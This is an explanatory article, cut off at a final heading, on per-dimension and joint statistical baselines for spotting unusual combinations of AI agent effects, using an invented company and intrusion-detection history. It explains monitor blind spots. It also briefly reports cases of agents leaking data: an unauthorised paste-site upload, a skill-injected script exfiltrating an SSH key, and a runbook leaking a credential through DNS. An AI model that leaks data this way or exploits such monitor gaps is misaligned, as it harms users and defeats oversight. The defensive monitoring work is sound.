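# Joint and per-dimension baselines for detecting unusual combinations of AI agent effects

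## What a baseline of agent effects is, and why combinations matter

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses outside tools to carry out a task for someone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition and uses roughly this one. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent with the right tools can query a database, send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice, often through a long series of steps that nobody watches one by one. Organisations that run agents therefore want to notice when one of them does something unusual. A common method, used in computer security long before agents existed, is to describe what a system normally does and raise an alert when its behaviour departs from that description.

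Comparing behaviour with a baseline works well when a single action is unusual, as when an agent that usually reads ten rows of a table reads a hundred thousand. It is harder when every action is ordinary and only the combination is strange. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. One of the company's agents had already retrieved the correct data locally, but then uploaded it to a public paste site without authorisation, solely to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. Agents routinely handle local data and contact websites, and the problem was that this agent did both with the same data.

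### Effects and capabilities

An effect is something an agent does to or through a system outside itself, such as reading a table, sending an email or deleting a file. The model's reasoning is not an effect, and neither is a draft it writes and discards. Effects vary in severity. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic studied millions of interactions between people and its agents and found that most actions were low-risk and reversible. Only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending a message to an external recipient. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a gate that checks an agent's tool calls, sorts the effects that matter for security into nine categories, including exposing a credential, sending data out, destroying files and tampering with the defence itself. The categories overlap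 on purpose, because reading a credential and transmitting it are separate steps that may belong to a single attack.

A capability is what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies, describes an organisation that gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The deletion of the logs is an effect that happened once, through a capability (write access) that the agent had from the first day.

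Some well-known safety advice concerns capabilities, such as the Forum's warning about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. An operator can act on that advice before the agent runs. But an agent with database access and a mail account has both capabilities in every session (one run of an agent on one assigned task), including a session in which it leaks the customer file. A monitor has to look at effects to distinguish that session from the others.

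A request also comes between a capability and an effect. A log entry for a call to a mail tool is good evidence that an email went out, though the mail server may have refused it. Zhang and colleagues say that the ledger in their system counts the requests it reviews, not confirmed external effects. Most monitoring of effects actually tracks requests and responses, and the difference matters most when a call fails or when a tool does more than its name suggests.

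### From logs to an effect record

A monitor gets its information about effects from logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies of such logs and distinguishes two ways of capturing them. Developers can build logging into the agent's framework, with hooks that run whenever the model calls a tool, or they can intercept traffic at a boundary the agent has to cross, such as a gateway in front of its tools or the operating system underneath it. Most of the systems in the survey build logging into the framework.

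A tool-call log typically records the tool's name, the arguments and the result for each call. This can be enough for a detector. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, collected at a gateway, because whoever deploys an agent often cannot see its prompts or reasoning.

A system log is lower-level and lists the programs that a process started, the files it opened and the hosts it contacted. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack that shows what a tool log can miss. The attacker adds one line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of work, and the line steers the agent to run a script called sync_cache.sh. The agent's tool log contains a single command that finished without error. The system calls show that the script opened the user's private SSH key, a login credential, and connected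 to an outside server. A monitor with only the tool log would have no combination to detect, because that log contains only one event. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn more generally that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary.

System logs, by contrast, record nearly everything at their level but contain little explanation of it. Wang and colleagues observe that records from the boundary usually carry less context about the agent, so someone must still match them to what the agent was doing. For instance, a record of a connection to a database server does not show whose records the agent read.

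Either kind of log can be used to build an effect record, which describes a session by listing one value for each monitored effect. Each entry is a dimension, and its value is either a yes or no or a quantity, such as the number of rows read. A record for a routine session might contain these values: customer database read, yes; rows read, 3; external email sent, no; files deleted, 0.

To produce that line, the monitor first groups log entries by session. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, has conventions for agents that help with this. The documentation of Axiom, a logging company, lists an agent identifier and a conversation or session identifier among the fields to include, but only "when available". Without them, the monitor has to infer where each session begins and ends. It then maps the raw entries onto named effects. Three different tools may all read the customer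 database, for example, and all three should count toward the same dimension. Finally, the monitor reduces the entries for each dimension to a yes, a no or a count.

The mapping from logged actions to dimensions tends to get less care than it needs. Wang and colleagues warn that logs with a uniform structure may not have a uniform meaning. For example, two tools may both log an action called "send" when one posts to an internal chat and the other emails a stranger. If the mapping puts both actions into one dimension, later statistics can't separate them.

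Bühler and colleagues compute a summary of each run that is close to an effect record. It lists commands, files and hosts, with a count for each. In three runs of one task, checking a bibliography for made-up citations, their agent contacted the reference database Crossref 145, 125 and 165 times. Such a record is compact and easy to compare, but it leaves out the order of events, the content of the messages, and whether the agent sent the same data that it read. Permissions are often missing too, because only a minority of the logging systems in the survey record what an agent was allowed to do.

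### Baselines and alerts

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that a monitor estimates from the effect records of past sessions. The monitor measures how far each new session's record is from the baseline and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. The alert may go to a person or pause the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of monitoring, "using rules or behavioural baselines".

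Commercial products already use baselines of agent activity. A Microsoft service determines a baseline for an agent's normal activity and flags, among other things, access to a resource that the agent does not usually use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests that the operator of a customer-support agent might track outbound email volume and the number of retrievals across customers, with an alarm when either metric leaves its usual range. In separate guidance, AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of agent metrics first.

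A baseline is useful only if an agent's behaviour is regular enough, which is open to doubt because language models are not deterministic. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 77 tasks and scored the similarity of the runs from 0 (no resources in common) to 1 (the same resources in the same proportions). With one OpenAI model, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. When the researchers replaced one or two of the runs with runs of a different task, the average fell to 0.30. Across three models, sets of runs from a single task were more similar than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons.

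So there is something for a baseline to learn, though the test was easy. The researchers took the foreign runs from whichever task had the most dissimilar instructions, and a monitor will often face subtler differences. A similarity of 0.60 also leaves room for plenty of harmless variation. In the bibliography task, for example, one of the three runs contacted two web search engines that the other two did not, and all three passed every test.

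### An invented example

Suppose a company uses one agent for two jobs. Half of its sessions handle refunds, and half prepare newsletters. The company has effect records for 10,000 past sessions. Two of the dimensions recorded are whether the agent read the customer database and whether it emailed an address outside the company. The company and all the numbers are invented.

| | Sent external email | Sent no external email | Total |
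|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer database | 18 | 4,492 | 4,510 |
| Did not read it | 4,492 | 998 | 5,490 |
| Total | 4,510 | 5,490 | 10,000 |

Taken singly, neither effect is remarkable. The agent read the database in 45.1% of sessions and sent external email in 45.1%. These are the marginal frequencies, meaning how often each effect occurs whatever else happens in the session. If the two effects had nothing to do with each other, one could predict the number of sessions with both by multiplying:

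0.451 × 0.451 × 10,000 ≈ 2,034

The actual number is 18, or about one session in 556. By the same arithmetic, about 3,014 sessions should have neither effect, but only 998 do. The agent nearly always produces one effect or the other, largely because refunds require the database and newsletters require email.

Suppose that in a new session the agent reads the database and sends an external email. A per-dimension baseline treats each dimension separately, so it contains the two figures of 45.1% but nothing about how they relate. Against this baseline, the session looks about as ordinary as any other. A joint baseline also includes how dimensions occur together, so it contains the 18 as well, and the session immediately stands out as unusual.

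A conjunction rule can also catch this session, and it needs no data from past sessions. It fires when two or more named effects or capabilities are present together. For example, someone worried about leaks can write a rule that raises an alert if the agent reads the customer database and sends external email in the same session. The rule fires regardless of how often the combination occurs, but it covers only the combinations its author thought of.

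A joint baseline may be harder to justify for a real agent than it is with two dimensions and 10,000 sessions. A real agent may have dozens of monitored effects and far fewer recorded sessions, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of effects. Many combinations will be rare for no interesting reason, and someone will have to review the alerts they trigger. If the pairs that matter are few and already known, a handful of rules might catch them with little effort. We therefore need to know when modelling combinations is worth the extra work.

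### Unusual and harmful

A baseline measures how unusual a session is, not how much harm it does. The 18 sessions in the table could include one in which a refund failed, the agent looked up the customer's address, and it wrote to her to apologise. This combination would be rare, but it would also be good service. Microsoft's product lets an administrator dismiss an alert about such a case as a "benign true positive", meaning that the behaviour really was anomalous but was also fine.

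A harmful combination can also be routine. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance task in which the agent's runbook, a list of standing instructions, includes reading a "deployment check" value from a local file and putting it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address system. The value is actually the server's API credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it there. If the runbook applies to every maintenance session, the file read and the DNS update occur together every time, so a joint baseline learns the pair as normal and a session without the leak looks anomalous.

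More sessions would not help, since they would only confirm that the pair is common. Zhang and colleagues argue that the security decision depends on who authorised the action and where the data in it came from. Counts of effects include neither piece of information. The table would have the same 18 in its corner whether the agent had written to the customers concerned or mailed their records to a competitor.

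## Baselines for each effect separately

A monitor can build a per-dimension baseline from past effect records in a single pass. For a yes/no dimension, it needs only the marginal frequency. For a quantity such as rows read, it can keep the mean and the spread, or divide the range into bins and count the sessions in each.

The monitor also scores a new session one dimension at a time, giving high scores to values that were rare in the past. The simplest way to turn these scores into a decision is to raise an alert whenever any single score crosses a threshold. This works well if one value is extreme, but it misses a session in which six effects are each slightly unusual, and every extra dimension adds another chance of a false alarm. The alternative is to add up the scores and set one threshold for the total.

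### Two ways of adding up

One common total is the summed surprise. The surprise of a value is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a value that occurs in half of all sessions carries one bit of surprise and a value that occurs in one session out of 1,024 carries ten. For a record with d dimensions, the total is:

summed surprise = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ p_d

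Here p₁ is the share of past sessions in which the first dimension had its current value, and so on for the other dimensions. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total is what the surprise of the whole record would be if its dimensions were independent.

A value that has never occurred before has a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise, so the monitor needs a minimum probability. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes an early intrusion detector from SRI International that used the same logarithm to score categories, such as which text editor a person ran. If a category was missing from someone's profile, IDES gave it a default probability of 0.001, which is about ten bits of surprise.

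The other total is the chi-squared distance, which suits counts. Nong Ye and colleagues used it to detect intrusions and compared it with a joint method. The formula is:

X² = (x₁ − m₁)²/m₁ + (x₂ − m₂)²/m₂ + … + (x_d − m_d)²/m_d

Each dimension adds (x − m)²/m to the distance, where x is its value in the new session and m is its mean over past sessions. Suppose an average session reads 100 rows and sends 4 emails. Twenty extra rows add 20²/100 = 4 to the distance, while twenty extra emails add 20²/4 = 100. Dividing by the mean keeps the dimensions with the highest counts from dominating the distance.

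Dividing by the mean is exactly right only when a count's variance equals its mean, as it does for counts of independent random events. Agents' counts may vary more than that. The three Crossref counts from Bühler and colleagues' bibliography task (145, 125 and 165) have a mean of 145 but a variance of 400, so ordinary variation would produce nearly three times the distance the formula allows for. Three runs give only a very rough estimate, but an operator should check the spread of each dimension before trusting the formula.

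The two totals can give very different results. Suppose every newsletter session sends exactly 500 emails and the other sessions send none, so that the mean is about 225. A session that sends 225 emails then has a distance of zero on this dimension, although the agent has never sent that number before, while an ordinary newsletter session has a distance of about 334. The summed surprise ranks these two sessions correctly if the bins are narrow enough, because the bin around 225 is then empty.

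Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, make the same point about a person who alternates between reading mail, which uses little processor time, and running large spreadsheets, which uses a lot. A run of medium values should look suspicious, but a mean would hide it. NIDES, SRI's successor to IDES, therefore sorted such quantities into 32 bins.

Binning assigns the same surprise to every value in the highest bin, whether it is ten thousand emails or ten million, whereas the chi-squared distance keeps growing with the value. Where volume matters, a monitor might reasonably compute both measures.

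### The blind spot

In the invented company's records, reading the customer database and sending external email each have a marginal frequency of 45.1%. Each effect therefore has a surprise of −log₂ 0.451 ≈ 1.15 bits, and a session with both scores about 2.3 bits when the effects are scored separately. If the company sets its threshold at seven bits, that session raises no alert. But only 18 sessions contained both effects, a frequency of 0.18%, so the surprise of the combination is about 9.1 bits, which is above the threshold.

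| Effects in the session | Past sessions | Summed surprise (bits) | Surprise of the observed combination (bits) | Chi-squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database read and external email | 18 | 2.30 | 9.12 | 1.34 |
| Database read only | 4,492 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| External email only | 4,492 | 2.01 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Neither | 998 | 1.73 | 3.32 | 0.90 |

The chi-squared distance, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, does no better than the summed surprise. Both give all four kinds of session similar scores. They also give the lowest score to sessions with neither effect, even though these are much rarer than sessions with exactly one.

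A lower threshold can't fix this if the monitor alerts on single values. To catch the 18 sessions, the monitor would need a threshold low enough that reading the database, or sending an external email, triggers an alert by itself. It would then flag all 4,510 sessions with that effect, including 4,492 in which the agent did nothing unusual.

In this table, a threshold of 2.2 bits on the summed surprise would flag the 18 sessions and no others, but that is a coincidence. The sum depends only on the marginal frequencies, which many different tables share. Suppose a second company's agent produces both effects in 4,510 sessions and neither in the other 5,490. Each effect again occurs in 45.1% of sessions, and the pair again scores 2.3 bits, but the same threshold would now flag 45.1% of all sessions, all of them routine. The two companies have identical per-dimension baselines, so an operator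 could not use those baselines to decide which threshold to choose.

The coincidence also disappears when the record has more dimensions. Suppose the first company also monitors whether the agent deletes a file, which happens in 10% of sessions. A deletion adds 3.32 bits to a session's score, and the absence of one adds 0.15. A session with the suspicious pair and no deletion then scores 2.45 bits, while an ordinary refund session in which the agent deletes a temporary file scores 5.34. Any threshold low enough to flag the suspicious pair also flags every session with a deletion.

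A value that occurs in at least 45.1% of sessions adds at most 1.15 bits to the total, whatever values the other dimensions take. So a per-dimension baseline is suited to finding a mean shift, where one or more dimensions take unusual values, but not a relationship anomaly, where each dimension is normal but the usual relation between them is broken.

### How SRI added correlations and then removed them

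This problem is almost as old as intrusion detection. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection built on profiles of single metrics, such as how often a person logs in. SRI based its intrusion detection system, IDES, on her model. The first prototype monitored only three measures for each user and compared each one separately with its historical mean.

The version of IDES that Lunt and colleagues described in 1988 used a joint baseline. It had 36 measures, spread across users, remote hosts and the monitored machine. Its main test computed how far a session was from the historical mean, relative to how the measures usually varied together. If the result fell outside the range expected 95% of the time, IDES raised an alert. To explain the alert, it then scored each measure separately and listed up to five that were more than two standard deviations from their means.

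By 1992 SRI had stopped using correlations between different measures in its score. As an interim solution, the team set them all to zero, which reduced the score to a sum of squares. *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992) gives three reasons for the change. With the correlations included, it was very hard to work out how much each measure had contributed to the score. The security officer could not decide which measures should count most, because the correlations fixed all the weights. The score also behaved badly when two measures had a strong negative correlation, between −0.8 and −1.0.

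The third reason is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor effects that rarely occur together. In the invented table, the correlation between reading the database and sending external email is about −0.81. IDES correlated abnormality scores rather than raw yes/no values, so the same problem would not necessarily arise here. Still, the company would want its monitor to learn a strong negative relation like this one.

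Lunt and colleagues planned to restore the correlations in the next generation of the system. Two years later, NIDES still used the simple form:

T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + S_n²)/n

Each S scores how abnormal recent behaviour is on one of n measures. For most measures, NIDES compares recent activity with the long-term profile and looks up how often a discrepancy at least this large occurred in the past. It then converts that share to S, with a share of 5% giving S = 1.96. S is capped at 4, so one measure can add at most 16/n to the average of S².

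All three SRI reports claim, in nearly the same words, that the system evaluates the total pattern of usage and not just each measure by itself. This was fully true in 1988. After the team removed the correlations, it was true only in that the system added the scores together.

Javitz and Valdes acknowledge the consequences elsewhere in their report, with two examples. In the first, a user only ever runs command "a" on file "b" and command "c" on file "d". An intruder who uses the same account and swaps the files will not raise an alert, because every command and every file is normal for that account. In the second, a user who works from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. opens a certain file every day, but only in the hour after lunch. If someone uses the file heavily between 9 and 10 one morning, NIDES does not flag it, because both the file and the hour are normal for this user.

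NIDES could in principle treat a pair of measures, such as file and hour, as one measure with a category for each combination. Javitz and Valdes decided against building this in, mainly because they feared there would be too many categories and too few observations of each. They still call the limited use of multivariate data one of the system's primary limitations.

They also mention that, despite the blind spot, NIDES may detect a changed relationship if the change makes the measures more strongly correlated. This makes sense because the sum of squares is largest when several measures are abnormal at once. If two measures used to become abnormal at different times and now do so together, the sum will reach extreme values more often.

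The independence assumption often attributed to methods like this one matters less for false alarms than one might expect. NIDES sets its alert threshold from past values of T² itself, which already reflect any relations between the measures. The false alarm rate, the share of normal sessions flagged, can therefore be about right even when the measures depend heavily on one another. If an operator instead calculated the threshold by multiplying separate probabilities, that dependence could make the false alarm rate wrong.

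### What separate baselines do well

The blind spot is a serious flaw, but SRI had sensible reasons for accepting it. A per-dimension baseline for 40 yes/no effects consists of 40 frequencies, and a monitor can learn the common ones quickly, though rare ones take longer. After 500 independent sessions, its estimate of a frequency near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the company gives its agent a new tool, the monitor adds a dimension and leaves the others unchanged.

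Such a baseline is also easy to keep up to date. Once a day, NIDES multiplied its old counts by a factor slightly below one and added the new day's counts. This halved the weight of old behaviour every 30 days and meant that NIDES didn't have to store the full history. Javitz and Valdes put the time to update one person's profiles at about a second on 1994 hardware.

A monitor that updates automatically may learn an intruder's behaviour as normal before anyone investigates. IDES had a partial remedy in 1988. It kept learning after an alert, but an administrator who later confirmed an intrusion could restore the profiles from before the update. Similarly, an operator who finds that an agent's skill has been leaking files would want to remove the affected sessions from the baseline.

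Perhaps the most important advantage is that an alert can identify the unusual effect. Javitz and Valdes expected at least 99% of activity on a typical system to be legitimate, so false alerts would outnumber real ones and take up much of the security officer's time. An officer can dismiss or pursue an alert much faster if it shows that the agent deleted 400 files when it normally deletes none or one. The correlated version of IDES made such explanations difficult, which was the first reason its designers gave for abandoning it.

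### Current detectors of this family

Modern software libraries include several detectors that work in much the same way. HBOS, the histogram-based outlier score, builds a histogram for each dimension and adds up the logarithms of the inverse bin heights, so it is essentially the summed surprise estimated from bins. Goldstein and Dengel (2012) state in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* that assuming independent features makes the method much faster than multivariate approaches but less precise. *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) describes HBOS as ideal for large datasets but limited in capturing interactions between features.

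COPOD (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is another per-dimension detector, though its name, short for copula-based outlier detection, might suggest otherwise. A copula is a function that links separate distributions into a joint one. But partway through its derivation, *COPOD* replaces the joint probability with a product of separate probabilities, a step that generally requires the dimensions to be independent.

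For each dimension, COPOD calculates the share of records with a value at least as low as the current one and the share with a value at least as high. It adds up the negative logarithms of these low-tail probabilities across dimensions, and separately those of the high-tail probabilities. A third sum uses, for each dimension, the probability from the side with the longer tail. The score is the largest of the three sums. For the invented agent, a session with both the database read and the external email again scores 2.3 bits.

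Tail probabilities and histograms can give different results for quantities. If about half of all sessions send no email and the rest send 500, a session with 225 emails has many sessions below it and many above it. Neither of its tail probabilities is small, so COPOD gives it a low score. HBOS would give it a high score because no other sessions fall in its histogram bin. ECOD, a later detector, also sums the logarithms of each dimension's tail probabilities, so it shares COPOD's weakness.

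Such scores can be split by dimension, so Li and colleagues plot each dimension's contribution against the values typical of the dataset to show what made a record stand out. For one tissue sample in a breast cancer dataset, three of nine features reached the 99th percentile: uniformity of cell size, the size of single epithelial cells and the amount of cell division.

They also compared COPOD with nine other detectors on 30 public datasets. COPOD had the highest average ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks anomalies above normal records, and was 1.5% ahead of the runner-up. Several of the detectors it beat consider dimensions together, including one based on clusters and one based on angles between points. So a detector that ignores relationships between dimensions can do very well on standard benchmarks, presumably because many of their anomalies have an extreme value in at least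 one dimension. None of these datasets records what AI agents do, and a leak consisting of one ordinary database read and one ordinary email would have no extreme value for COPOD to detect.

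## Models of the joint distribution

Denning's 1987 model mostly examined one metric at a time, but one of the statistical methods she proposed was a "multivariate model" based on correlations among two or more metrics, such as a program's processor time and input/output use. She thought it would be useful if experiments showed that combining related measures separated normal from abnormal behaviour better than using each one alone. A monitor needs a model of this kind to catch the invented company's session that combined a database read with an external email. Several such models are available, and they differ mainly in which relations between effects they can represent.

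### Hotelling's T-squared

For quantities, a standard choice is Hotelling's T-squared, named after the statistician Harold Hotelling:

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of values in the new session, m is the list of past means, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Fitting the model means estimating m and S from past sessions. If there are only two measures, each standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r, the formula becomes:

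T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²)

Suppose that in refund sessions the number of orders the agent looks up and the number of refunds it issues have a correlation of 0.9. A session two standard deviations above the mean on both counts has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 ≈ 4.2. A session two standard deviations above the mean on look-ups and two below on refunds has a squared distance of (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. A distance that ignores the correlation adds the squares and gives 8 for both sessions.

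T² can be calculated from the sum and the difference of the two measures. Because the measures usually rise and fall together, their sum varies a lot (its variance is 3.8) and their difference varies very little (0.2). At (2, 2), the sum is 4 and the difference is 0, so T² is 4²/3.8 ≈ 4.2. At (2, −2), the sum is 0 and the difference is 4, so T² is 4²/0.2 = 80. If the measures follow a normal distribution and the monitor has good estimates of the means and the correlation, about 95% of sessions score below 6.

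A relationship anomaly can therefore stand out even if no single value is extreme. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter on quality control, notes that an observation of two measures can fall outside the ellipse drawn by a joint test yet well within the separate limits for each measure. In the refund example, a session at (1.5, −1.5) is within two standard deviations on each measure, but its T² is 45.

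The main test in the 1988 version of IDES was of this type. With the formula, a small error in the estimated correlation can change the score greatly when the measures are strongly correlated. Suppose the true correlation is 0.97 but the monitor estimates it as 0.99. A session at (0.3, −0.3), which is almost average on both measures, then scores 18 instead of 6.

T² is less suited to yes/no effects. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, the invented company's sessions with both effects score 13.1 and those with exactly one score 1.2, a much clearer separation than the chi-squared distance gives. But sessions with neither effect score 8.8, even though they make up one session in ten, so a threshold of 6 would flag 998 ordinary sessions along with the 18 that have both effects. This happens because T² measures distance from the centre of a single cloud of points, but these records sit in separate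 clumps. T² also uses only straight-line relations between pairs, so it can't represent a rule involving three effects at once.

### Frequency tables and dependency trees

For yes/no and categorical effects, the most direct joint baseline is a full frequency table. The monitor counts how many past sessions had each complete effect record and scores a new session by the surprise of its record. The company's two-by-two table is an example, and it assigns 9.1 bits of surprise to the session with both effects.

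A full table can represent any relation, including one that appears only when several effects occur together. But each additional yes/no dimension doubles the number of cells, and most soon contain no past sessions. An empty cell could mean that a combination is forbidden, or merely that nobody has needed it yet. The table also treats two records that differ in one trivial effect as separate, so nothing the monitor learns about one carries over to the other.

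Chow and Liu (1968), in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, proposed a simpler model in which each dimension depends directly on at most one other. The dimensions and their links form a tree. To choose the links, the monitor calculates the mutual information of every pair of dimensions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

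I(X, Y) = sum over all pairs of values of P(x, y) · log₂[P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y))]

For the database read and the external email, this comes to 0.60 bits. Each effect alone has 0.99 bits of uncertainty, so knowing whether the agent read the database removes about 60% of the uncertainty about whether it sent an email.

The monitor sorts the pairs from highest to lowest mutual information and adds links in that order, skipping any link that would close a loop. Chow and Liu proved that this produces the tree closest to the original distribution, by a standard measure of the information lost. With 40 dimensions, the monitor only has to calculate mutual information for 780 pairs, rather than try more than 10⁶⁰ possible trees.

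To score a session, the monitor starts at one dimension and multiplies conditional probabilities along the links. Suppose the company's tree links both external email and file deletion to the database read, and the agent deletes a file in 10% of sessions whether or not it reads the database. A session with the read, the email and no deletion has this probability:

0.451 × 0.0040 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0016

The surprise is about 9.3 bits, of which 8.0 come from the middle factor, the probability of an external email given a database read. An alert can report that factor directly. This partly solves the IDES team's problem of explaining scores that include correlations.

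Chow and Liu illustrated the method with a distribution over four yes/no variables. On their measure, where 0 is a perfect match, the best tree scored 0.094 and assuming independence scored 0.364. They also tested the method on about 19,000 numerals that four department store clerks had printed by hand. A scanner turned each numeral into 96 yes/no measurements, and Chow and Liu fitted a separate tree for each digit on 6,947 samples.

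On the 12,000 test samples, the trees misclassified 0.417% of numerals, compared with 0.901% for a model that treated the measurements as independent. A model in which each measurement depended on the one before it had an error rate of 0.829%, so most of the gain came from choosing good links rather than from merely having links. However, this test measured classification with labelled examples of every digit, and a monitor looking for unusual sessions has no labelled examples of the leak it is meant to detect.

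Choosing links by mutual information has a drawback for security, because mutual information is an average over all sessions. Suppose that in 10,000 sessions, two effects each occur in 5% of sessions and never together. If they were independent, they would be expected to occur together in 25 sessions, so the absence of such sessions is quite strong evidence of a conflict. But their mutual information is only about 0.004 bits. If each effect has a stronger link elsewhere, the tree will probably omit the link between these two, and the model may then treat a session with both effects as ordinary.

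### Bayesian networks and mixtures

A Bayesian network relaxes the limit of one link per dimension. Each dimension can depend on several others, called its parents, as long as following the arrows never leads back to the start. The probability of a record is the product of one factor for each dimension:

P(x₁, …, x_d) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x_d | parents of x_d)

If no dimension has parents, this is the independence assumption again. If each has at most one, it is a tree.

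Suppose the company requires human approval before the agent emails customer data outside the company, but not before it sends newsletters, and the log records each approval. An external email is then unusual only when the agent has read the database and has no approval. A network can give the email dimension two parents, the database read and the approval, and learn a separate frequency for each of their four combinations, whereas a tree can include only one of these parents.

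The right structure is harder to find, however. Yao, Lendasse and Corona (2011), in *Locating Anomalies Using Bayesian Factorizations and Masks*, note that learning the structure is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that finds the best network quickly in every case. They used a random search that moves between candidate networks and favours those that fit the data well. They then used the chosen network's factors to mark which attributes of a record were odd.

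The Bayesian network method was tested on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, with benign samples treated as normal and malignant ones as anomalies. In the version with the fewest malignant samples, it flagged all 81 of them, but also 137 of the 213 distinct benign samples. The method counted a factor as anomalous if it was closer, on a logarithmic scale, to the lowest value in the data than to the highest. This rule doesn't control the false alarm rate, so the poor result is weak evidence against Bayesian networks in general. A monitor could keep the same network and set its threshold from the scores of past sessions.

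A Bayesian network's explanation of why a record is unusual can depend on an arbitrary choice of arrow direction. In a small example from Yao and colleagues, two networks tied for the best fit. One made the third attribute depend on the first, and the other made the first depend on the third. Reversing a single arrow like this leaves the probability of every record unchanged but changes which attribute looks surprising. An alert about the company's agent could equally well report an unexpected email after a database read or an unexpected database read in an email session, so it should show the pair.

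A mixture model assumes instead that sessions come in a few hidden types. Each type has its own frequency for every effect, and effects are independent within a type. To score a session, the monitor averages its probability under each type, weighted by how common the type is. To fit the model, the monitor starts with a guess at the types, estimates how likely each past session is to belong to each one, recalculates the frequencies from those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

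Two types are enough to reproduce the company's table exactly. Half of the sessions belong to a type in which the agent reads the database 90% of the time and sends external email 0.2% of the time. The other half belong to a type with the two rates reversed. The probability of both effects is 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018 under either type, which matches the 18 sessions in 10,000. With only two dimensions, other pairs of types would fit equally well, so the monitor would need more effects in the record to identify refunds and newsletters with any confidence.

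Mixtures represent relations that exist because an agent does several kinds of work well, but they are less suited to relations within one kind of work, such as the rule that an approval must accompany an email. The monitor can capture such a rule by adding more types or fitting a tree within each type, but both give it more parameters to learn.

Neural density models are the most flexible option. A common design, the autoregressive model, predicts each dimension from all the earlier ones and multiplies the predictions, so with enough data it could represent almost any relation. Their record as anomaly detectors is mixed. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) cite several experiments in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. They argue that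 this problem would remain even with a perfect density estimate, whereas other researchers have blamed poor estimates or the difficulty of working in many dimensions.

### Rare values and odd combinations

All the categorical models above assign a probability to the complete record, so a detector can flag records with a low probability. *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets* (Das, Schneider and Neill, 2008) describes this as the typical way to use a Bayesian network for anomaly detection. But a low joint probability may only mean that the record contains one rare value, not that the combination is unusual.

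Suppose the company's agent also posts to an internal wiki in 10 of 10,000 sessions, regardless of what else it is doing. An ordinary refund session with a wiki post has a surprise of 11.1 bits, about ten of which come from the post. The session with a database read and an external email has a surprise of only 9.1 bits, so ranking sessions by joint probability, least probable first, places the harmless session with the wiki post above it.

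*Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets* (Das and Schneider, 2007) makes this criticism of the likelihood approach and notes that rare values are sometimes not what the user wants to find. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) illustrates the alternative with an example. Many people are beautiful and many are brainy, but few Nobel Prize winners also win beauty pageants. Someone who did both would stand out because of the combination, even though neither quality is especially rare.

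Das and Schneider's remedy is to compare how often values occur together with how often they occur separately. The later paper by Das and colleagues gives the formula. For two sets of attributes that do not overlap, with values a and b in the record being tested, the ratio score is:

r(a, b) = P(a, b)/(P(a) × P(b))

A ratio of 1 means that the two occur together as often as they would if they were independent. A ratio far below 1 means that they occur together much less often than that, so a record with both is suspicious. For the company's agent, the ratio is 0.0018/0.2034 ≈ 0.009.

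| Effects in the session | Past sessions | Expected if independent | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database read and external email | 18 | 2,034 | 0.009 |
| Database read only | 4,492 | 2,476 | 1.81 |
| External email only | 4,492 | 2,476 | 1.81 |
| Neither | 998 | 3,014 | 0.33 |

There is a simple relation between this ratio and the scores discussed so far:

surprise of the combination = summed surprise − log₂ r

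For the session with both effects, the summed surprise is 2.3 bits and the ratio adds 6.8, for a total of 9.1. For the refund session with a wiki post, the summed surprise is about 12 bits and the ratio subtracts 0.9. A joint probability reflects both how rare the parts are and how odd their combination is, while the ratio measures only how odd the combination is.

The ratio can also show that an expected action is missing, because "no" is a value like any other. Suppose that in 10,000 sessions, the agent issues refunds in 4,500, reads the refund policy in 4,500, and does both in 4,491. If the two actions were independent, we would expect 2,475 sessions with a refund but no policy check, and there are only 9. A new session that issues a refund without checking the policy therefore has a ratio of about 0.004.

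### How the ratio treats rare values

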